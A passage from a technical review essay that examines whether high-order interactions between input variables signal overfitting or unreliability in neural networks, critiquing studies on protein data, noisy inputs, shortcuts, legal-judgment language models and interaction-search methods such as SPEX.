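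*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a related result for variables that never change during training. If a function fits the data and uses such a variable, replacing the variable with its constant value gives a function that fits equally well and has a lower degree. The lowest-degree fit therefore always ignores the variable, and it fails once the variable changes if the target depends on it. A network trained on short sums, where the leading digits are always blank, could fail similarly when adding longer numbers.

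Both results concern the lowest-degree fit, which a trained network may only approximate. *Neural Redshift* (2024) cites work in which Abbe and colleagues propose that typical networks are biased toward low-degree terms. The networks that Gorji and colleagues trained had a similar bias.

### Proteins, processors and tables

As a remedy, Gorji and colleagues propose penalizing the total absolute size of all terms, whatever their degree, so that the network uses few of them. With ten inputs, this penalty can be calculated exactly from 1,024 outputs at each training step, and a network trained this way recovered all five terms of the target.

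With 100 inputs, the exact calculation would need 2^100 outputs. The method therefore sorts the terms at random into 2^b groups at each step and penalizes the absolute value of each group's total. With b = 10, this takes 1,024 outputs however many inputs there are. If two large terms of opposite sign land in the same group, they can cancel and escape the penalty. For 25 important terms, the paper's formula gives an average of 0.56 such collisions at b = 10 and 4.5 at b = 7. Because the method draws new groups at every step, no one collision lasts.

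On artificial targets with 25, 50 and 100 inputs, the penalty improved predictions at every training-set size. Gorji and colleagues also tested three protein datasets and one dataset of graphics processor settings, using 40 to 2,000 training examples. Their networks predicted held-out data better than standard networks, tree ensembles and a sparse linear model in nearly all cases, though sometimes by a smaller margin than on artificial data. Part of the gain may come from removing false low-degree terms, so the gain does not measure how much the high-degree terms contribute.

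One of the protein datasets covers all 8,192 combinations of 13 mutations in a fluorescent protein from a sea anemone, so every term could be calculated exactly. Among the 100 largest terms, those of degrees three and four had a combined squared size comparable to that of the degree-one terms. A curved output scale may explain some of this, as in the data that Sailer and Harms corrected, but a network needs these terms to predict the measured values, whatever their cause.

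Gorji and colleagues also fitted a function with few terms to the protein data and the processor data, then compared two ways of deleting its terms. Deleting the smallest terms first preserved accuracy on held-out data better than deleting the highest-degree terms first. They conclude that a term's size matters and its degree does not. The claim about size is well supported but unsurprising, since removing a small term can change the predictions only a little. Testing the claim about degree would require comparing terms of equal size. If high-degree terms were false more often than low-degree terms of the same size, degree would still be informative.

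High-order interactions may also be correct in networks for tabular data. Deng and colleagues found that these networks had stronger high-order interactions than networks for images. They suggest in a footnote that classifying images may depend mainly on low orders and classifying tables mainly on high ones. The difference could also come from their measure, the multi-order interaction. At the highest order, a pair of columns in a table has only one context, so random differences cannot cancel as they can across the many high-order contexts in a photograph.

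The training experiments by Deng and colleagues also give reason for doubt, because favouring low orders instead of high ones made little difference to final test accuracy on the TV news data.

### Learning from noisy inputs

Noise in the data can make a low-order rule stable and help it transfer well even when the rule is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 1 only when three bits are all on, and each bit has a 25% chance of flipping before the network sees it. Even when the network sees all three bits on, the original bits were all on only 42% of the time, so the best prediction is always 0.

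| | Accuracy on noisy inputs | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| True rule (AND of three bits) | 85.5% | 100% |

Validation on noisy data would favour the constant, which has no interactions at all.

Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, tested whether this happens in trained networks. They trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on five to eight bits, flipping input bits at random but leaving the labels correct. The transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy validation data and overfitted little, but they usually failed to learn the true function. They were worst at learning it when the best rule for noisy inputs was much simpler than the true one.

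"Simpler" here means less sensitive. A function's sensitivity is the average number of single bits that would change its answer if flipped. It is 4 for a parity of four bits, 0.75 for an AND of three, and 0 for a constant. Sensitivity is closely related to order, because for a yes-or-no function with outputs of +1 and −1, it equals the average degree of the terms in the ±1 form, weighted by their squared coefficients. A random function of n bits has an average sensitivity of n/2. When each input bit has a 25% chance of being flipped, the best rule for noisy inputs has a sensitivity of about 0.3n, according to a formula that Peters and colleagues derive for large n.

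The best noisy rule is usually also more accurate on noisy data, which alone could explain why the transformers learned it. To separate the two causes, Peters and colleagues constructed a target that was almost as accurate on noisy inputs as the best rule but far more sensitive. The transformers still learned the less sensitive rule. When the training loss also rewarded sensitivity, they learned the true function, but only within a narrow range of reward sizes. LSTMs, an older architecture that processes its input one step at a time, instead failed by memorizing the training data.

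The transformers overfit little but still got the wrong answer, which is evidence against treating a small loss gap as a sign of correctness. Sensitive functions can still sometimes be learned from noisy data. The best predictor of a parity from noisy bits is the parity of those noisy bits, and the transformers sometimes learned a parity of four bits among 20 even with noise. Peters and colleagues caution that the failure requires fairly high noise rates, which natural datasets may not have.

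### Shortcuts

Flipped bits are artificial, but real datasets often contain a simple cue that happens to predict the label. Suppose that water in the background correctly distinguishes seabirds from other birds in 95% of photographs, and the combined shape of beak, wings and feet does so in 92%. A network that relies on the water will do better than one that relies on shape, both on the training data and on test data from the same collection. But the water won't help it classify photographs from a zoo where seabirds and other birds stand beside a pond equally often, while the shape will still be useful there.

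The baseline-model test would classify the water interaction as generalizable, because the test photographs contain the same coincidence and the second network would learn it too. Looking for cancellation would not expose the problem either, because the water consistently counts in favour of the right class. Gorji and colleagues cite Shah and colleagues (2020) as among the few who have studied how a preference for simplicity can harm generalization. That preference is more often credited with improving it.

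### Legal judgments

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), also from Quanshi Zhang's group, tested language models' interactions against expert opinion instead of a second network. It examined four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, two of them specialised in law. Two senior legal experts chose ten phrases from each criminal or human-rights case as input variables. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then marked each phrase as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant, or forbidden, which mostly meant it described someone else's actions.

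In one case, Andy chased Charlie with an axe and bit him, and Bob then killed Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM-7B-Instruct, a model trained on English legal texts, correctly judged that Andy had committed assault. Its interactions included the single phrases "slightly injured" (+0.47) and "bit" (+0.33), but "death" (−1.04) and "with a shovel" (+0.93) had stronger effects, although both concern Bob. By the study's measure, only 41.5% of the interaction strength was reliable.

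Across the datasets, more than half of the interactions were unreliable on this measure, meaning that experts rejected them. Yet most of the strength was at low orders, both for all interactions and for the reliable ones alone. This dominance of low orders is more striking because the study learned its baseline values with the method that penalizes low-order strength.

However, the definition of "reliable" makes orders hard to compare. An AND interaction counts as reliable if it includes at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. The table shows what share of all possible AND interactions would count as reliable in two cases. The shovel case has four relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden phrases, and a second case, about a punch, has four relevant and six irrelevant ones.

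| Order | Shovel case | Punch case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 31% | 67% |
| 3 | 17% | 83% |
| 5 | 2% | 98% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% |

A model with random interactions would seem to have unreliable high orders in the first case and reliable ones in the second. (OR interactions avoid this problem because the study divides each effect equally among its phrases, so the average is 40% at every order in both cases.) A fair test would compare the reliable share at each order with the share expected by chance in the same case.

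The definition may also penalize correct reasoning. The effect of "death" is measured by comparing two versions of the text, both with the other nine phrases masked, so neither version shows that Bob hit Charlie with a shovel. Suspecting Andy may be reasonable without that information. When the masked phrases are restored, a good model should cancel the effect, which takes a higher-order interaction among "hit", "with a shovel" and "death". That interaction contains forbidden phrases, so the study would count the correction as a second error.

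Masking all four forbidden phrases at once, while leaving the rest of the text visible, would show their net effect on the model's score. If the score barely changed, the model was treating them as not being about Andy.

The study's evidence from replacing phrases is stronger because replacement changes the facts without hiding any. In a third case, two men with a knife robbed a judge on his way home, and SaulLM's output was "Robbery". The output changed to "Not mentioned" when the researchers made the victim a volunteer or a programmer, but stayed the same when they made him a lawyer or a policeman. One interaction involved only the phrase "a judge" and had an effect of +0.19. Another, of order three, combined the occupation with "a day's work" and "belongings", and its effect fell from 0.22 to 0.06 when the judge became a volunteer. Changing the occupation revealed the model's mistake,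 which involved both a low-order and a higher-order interaction and could not be identified from their order.

Heavy cancellation can also occur without many high-order interactions, as it did in the legal models, which complicates its use as a warning sign. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, between 63% and 98% of the interaction strength cancelled out, even though most of that strength was at low orders.

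### How far the counterexamples reach

Zhang's group could reply that its claim is about tendencies in natural data. Liu and colleagues write that low-order interactions are "generally" more stable, and one unstable parity function does not refute that. Parity is also unlike most photographs. Covering one patch of a bird rarely makes it look like another species, because the rest of the picture repeats much of the same information.

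*Neural Redshift* offers some support for this reply. It argues that an architecture biases a network toward a particular level of complexity, which need not be low. On this account, networks generalize because common components, such as ReLUs, bias them toward low complexity, which often matches the target. A bias toward low orders helps when the target is simple, as in many natural tasks, but harms predictions when it is complex, as in parity and perhaps some proteins.

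The reply is fairly convincing for stability. Liu and colleagues added small random noise to the inputs of six image networks and two networks for tabular data. They divided the average size of the effects at each order by the square root of their average variance. Unlike the ratio in the Bayesian experiments, this one does not depend on the scale of the output, and it still fell as order rose. But it averages over sets with almost no effect, so the decline may be less steep for the interactions that matter.

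Whether the low-order errors that Gorji and colleagues found also occur elsewhere depends more on the task. The errors came from training sets that covered a small part of the possible inputs, which is common for protein data and many tabular datasets. A large collection of photographs may produce fewer false low-order patterns, but this would have to be measured for each kind of data.

The reply does not work for correctness, because shortcuts and irrelevant occupations are tendencies of natural data too. Zhang's group can fairly answer that, under the group's definition, a shortcut is generalizable if it holds in the test data. But the group then gives up any claim about what happens when conditions change.

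Researchers could extend the baseline-model test to new conditions by training the second network on photographs in which water appears equally often behind every kind of bird, instead of on more photographs from the same collection. The target model's water interaction should then have no match in the second network, though its interactions among parts of the bird should still be matched. Comparing the shared strength at each order with the result of the ordinary test would show which orders lose the most. If the largest losses were at orders one and two, low order would be a warning sign in those conditions.

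## Can order serve as a reliability measure in practice?

A measure with known exceptions can still be useful if it is right often enough and costs less than the alternatives. Order has one possible advantage over a test set, which is that a user can compute it for a single input without any other data. (The studies usually explain the log odds of the correct class, but a user who doesn't know the correct class could explain the predicted one.)

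### Proposed uses

Zhang, Lin and colleagues suggest judging overfitting separately for each sample, treating high-order interactions and interactions that cancel each other out as warning signs. A confident output may be unreliable if it depends on such interactions, while an unconfident output may be sound if it depends on a few simple ones.

The group's experiments on mislabelled images and training phases give this some indirect support, but they do not test the advice about confident outputs. A direct test would discard the 10% of unseen images with the highest average order and measure accuracy on the rest. To be useful, this would need to give higher accuracy than discarding the 10% with the lowest confidence, because confidence requires no extra computation.

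The same reasoning suggests removing samples that the network overfits during training, or stopping training when high-order interactions appear. None of the experiments described so far tests either use. Removing samples is risky because a network with different early layers may have high average orders on entirely different samples. Many of the removed samples could also have correct labels, and a network may need difficult examples to learn a difficult task.

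The standard method of early stopping is to end training when the loss on held-out data no longer falls. Computing interactions on 50 images with ten variables each requires running the network on 51,200 masked inputs, which is enough runs to measure the loss on 51,200 complete images instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found that test accuracy was still rising when higher-order interactions returned, so stopping at that point could be too early.

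In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use, which they call communicative learning. People would inspect a network's interactions and adjust them directly, to complement ordinary training. This is still only a proposal, and it would require a reliable way to choose which interactions to change.

### Order as a classifier

In the 2026 baseline-model test on VGG-16, selecting interactions by order alone would misclassify some effects. Keeping first-order interactions would retain some effects that do not carry over (up to 30% of the first-order total), and discarding sixth-order ones would lose some that do (about a third of the sixth-order total).

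How much this rule helps depends on how strong each order is. With the generalizable share set to exactly 70% at order one and 32.75% at order six, the table shows how much of the combined strength each policy classifies correctly.

| Strength at order one compared with order six | Keep both orders | Discard order six |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 51% | 69% |
| 4 times as strong | 63% | 69% |
| 10 times as strong | 67% | 70% |

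The rule is right for about 70% of the interaction strength in each case. But if most of the strength is at order one, keeping every interaction works nearly as well.

Order is also only a weak indicator of how well a whole sample's interactions generalize. Suppose one sample has 80% of its interaction strength at order one and 20% at order six, and another has the reverse. If the published share that generalizes at each order applied to both samples, 63% of the first sample's effect would generalize, compared with 40% of the second's. These are extreme cases, so most pairs of samples would differ by less.

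The size of an effect may be a better guide than its order, as Gorji and colleagues concluded from deleting terms. Researchers could use size alone to predict which interactions generalize, then add order to see whether the predictions improve. They would also need more than one pair of networks, because a cut-off chosen for this VGG-16 might not suit another architecture, baseline value or patch size.

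### What ten variables can show

The number of masked inputs doubles with each added variable, so the experiments use about ten variables and cannot find an order above ten. These variables are only a sample of the input, so the measured order can also be much lower than the number of parts in a pattern. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, for example, used ten of the 36 central patches in most images and ten of the 30 clusters of points in each 3D object.

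Suppose a network responds only when five particular patches out of 36 are all visible. If the patches outside the sample always stay visible, as in the 2026 experiments, the measured order is the number of those five patches that are in the sample.

| Patches of the pattern in the sample | Measured order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no interaction | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 3 | 10% |
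| 4 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.07% |

The five-patch pattern appears at order one or two in 71% of samples, and at order five in fewer than one in 1,000. A low measured order is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a simple pattern. Another sample of patches from the same photograph could give a different order, so a reliability score for one photograph would have to average many samples, and each sample requires 1,024 masked inputs. Choosing the ten most active blocks, as in the 2026 study, avoids this variation but can still make the measured order too low.

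Masking internal features instead of pixels adds another limit. In the 2026 experiments on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs, Zhang and colleagues masked blocks of features after the fourth ReLU layer. Each feature there depends on a square of 14 × 14 pixels, and each block covers about 44 pixels in each direction, so features just outside a masked block still carry some information about its edges. The method also cannot detect how the earlier layers combined pixels within a block, so the results describe only how later layers combine blocks of features.

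### The assumption about high orders

In 2024, Ren, Gao and colleagues proved that interactions are sparse under three conditions, including that no interaction exceeds a chosen order M. They justified this condition partly by arguing that people usually regard interactions among very many variables as overfitted and that networks do not commonly learn them. Later papers, including Ren and colleagues' work on training dynamics, cite the theorem to justify treating interactions as a network's actual patterns, then use those patterns to study overfitting. This reasoning is partly circular, because the belief that high-order interactions are overfitted helps justify the method that is supposed to test it.

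The circularity does not invalidate the measurements, because the interactions reproduce every masked score whether or not the condition holds, and researchers can count the salient ones without the theorem. The condition was also mild when Ren, Gao and colleagues tested their theorem with ten variables. They set M to nine, which excluded only the single interaction of order ten. The theorem's upper limit then averaged 184 to 293 salient interactions per input, depending on the network, while the networks had 29 to 54.

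Another condition is monotonicity, which requires the average score to rise as more variables become visible. It held for 84.5% to 89.9% of sentences in three language models. The sentences that failed it had more salient interactions on average (80 versus 51 in LLaMA-7B), but still a small fraction of the 1,024 possible interactions.

The 2026 version keeps monotonicity but replaces the limit on order with smoothness. Let a_k be the average score when k of the n variables are visible, scaled so that the fully masked input scores 0 and the full input at most 1. Smoothness requires

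|a_{k+2} − 2a_{k+1} + a_k| ≤ C/n

for every k, where C is a constant. In other words, the benefit of unmasking one more variable cannot change abruptly. Researchers can check this without deciding which interactions are overfitted, so the new condition removes the circularity.

Smoothness still restricts high orders indirectly. If a network has a single AND interaction of order k with an effect of 1, C must be at least k(k − 1)/(n − 1). With n = 10 variables, this minimum is 0.2 at order two, 2.2 at order five and 10 at order ten. A small C therefore rules out a network whose only interaction is high-order and has a large effect.

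The theorem's two conditions concern averages, so they cannot detect high-order effects that cancel. For example, two order-seven interactions of +5 and −5 leave every average unchanged. To account for this, the theorem divides its limit on the number of salient interactions by η, the fraction of the total strength that remains after effects of the same order and type offset each other. Zhang and colleagues measured η instead of deriving it, and found averages of 0.376 in language models and 0.247 in image networks. An η of 0.25 makes the limit four times as high as without cancellation. The limit is therefore least restrictive for samples whose interactions cancel heavily, and the group considers such cancellation a warning sign.

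### Methods that cap the order

Other researchers limit interaction order to save computation or make explanations easier to read. An input with 100 variables has about 79 million sets of five or fewer, too many to calculate or inspect one by one. The Shapley-Taylor index (Sundararajan and colleagues, 2020) and Faith-Shap (Tsai and colleagues, 2023) therefore report interactions only up to a chosen order.

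Shapley-Taylor divides each effect above this cap equally among its subsets at the highest permitted order. Faith-Shap finds the capped set of AND effects that best fits the scores on masked inputs, which can also change effects below the highest permitted order. The table applies both methods, with a cap of two, to the three-variable example from the first section, using formulas from *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

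| | All orders | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of variables 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, −0.67 |
| Effects of pairs 12, 13, 23 | 3, 0, 0 | 4.33, 1.33, 1.33 | 5, 2, 2 |
| Effect of the triple | 4 | not reported | not reported |
| Reconstructed score, full input | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Reconstructed score, variable 3 masked | 5 | 6.33 | 5.67 |

Both capped explanations give the correct score on the full input but not when variable 3 is masked. They also represent the triple effect as stronger pairwise effects. A user who treats high order as a warning sign would find nothing suspicious, however large the triple effect was.

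### Searching long inputs

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) searches for interactions among as many as 1,000 inputs. It assumes that only a few interactions matter and chooses masks in a pattern based on error-correcting codes, so it can find those few without testing every possible interaction. It uses the ±1 form. An earlier method from some of the same researchers searched for AND interactions directly and failed in practice because the AND form amplified noise.

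SPEX still needs about 20,000 masked inputs to find interactions among up to five of 100 variables. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. It runs the language model on randomly masked inputs, trains decision trees to predict the outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

Kang and colleagues report that most important interactions involve fewer than five inputs. However, they set their search to handle interactions of up to about five inputs, so it could easily miss larger ones. Order in the ±1 form also differs from AND order. A single AND of five variables has 32 coefficients of equal magnitude in the ±1 form, one for each subset of the variables, and only one of them has order five.

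This difference also affects the main finding behind ProxySPEX, that large interactions usually come with lower-order ones. Butler and colleagues took the largest coefficients for film reviews and captioned images, removed one variable at a time from each coefficient's set, and checked whether the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% did. But this does not show that high-order AND interactions usually come with low-order ones, because a single AND interaction would score 100% on this test even with no lower-order AND effects. In simulations where large fifth-order coefficients had no large subsets, the decision trees performed poorly.

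Limiting an explanation to order one made it less accurate in both studies. SPEX reproduced the model's outputs on masked inputs up to 20% more accurately than first-order methods, and ProxySPEX about 15% to 25% more accurately. These comparisons combine all higher orders, so stopping at order two or three might lose much less accuracy.

A low-order explanation can fit masked inputs closely and still miss an important high-order interaction. Suppose each of ten variables adds 0.5 to the score, and an AND of all ten adds another 5. The best first-order explanation has an R² of 0.96 over all 1,024 masked inputs, because the AND is present on only one of them. That one is the original input, where the true score is 10 but the explanation gives about 5. A high R² on random masks is therefore weak evidence that a particular output does not depend on high-order interactions.

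Two examples from Kang and colleagues show that interactions of similar order can capture the relevant information or favour a wrong answer. In one, answering a question required three sentences out of 128, and the strongest third-order interaction joined exactly those three. The other used a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both uses of "trolley" that favoured the wrong answer.

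Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but a user could have become suspicious without seeing a high-order interaction, because Shapley values also showed that the two uses of "trolley" contributed most to the wrong answer.

### Direct checks

The baseline-model test checks directly whether an interaction recurs in a network trained on other data. Order can at best predict the result, so it needs to take less computation. It does for one input, because computing the interactions takes 1,024 runs of the network and no training, but it may not for many inputs. Training VGG-16 for 256 epochs on half of Tiny-ImageNet takes about as much computation as 38 million runs, assuming that each training step takes three times as much as a run. Computing interactions on about 37,500 inputs would take the same amount.

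A user who trains a second network can compare the two networks' predictions on each new input with only one extra run. If the networks choose different classes, at least one must be wrong, which is a clearer warning than a high average order. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both networks may rely on the same shortcut. Comparing their interactions could reveal the shortcut, but only if the user recognises it as one.

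Few users can retrain a large language model, but they can compare two existing models or change facts in the prompt. Changing facts revealed a mistake in the legal study that order did not. Order might still help a user decide which interactions to check first when an explanation contains dozens of them, but it would have to work better than starting with the largest effects.

### Independent evidence

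The Jaccard tests, the baseline-model tests, and the experiments on training phases and mislabelled images all come from Quanshi Zhang's group. The studies share many methods, including ten-variable samples and masked internal features, so their agreement does not rule out an error that affects them all.

Researchers outside the group have found support for related claims. SPEX and ProxySPEX show that a small number of interactions can reproduce much of a language model's behaviour. Lengerich and colleagues linked higher orders to fitting noise, although Gorji and colleagues found overfitting at low degrees too. None of these studies repeats the Jaccard or baseline-model test.

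An outside group could start from the code that Ren, Gao and colleagues have released for their sparsity experiments. A useful replication would run the baseline-model test on several architectures, masking pixels instead of internal features. It would also include the missing control, a second network trained on the same data with a different random seed.
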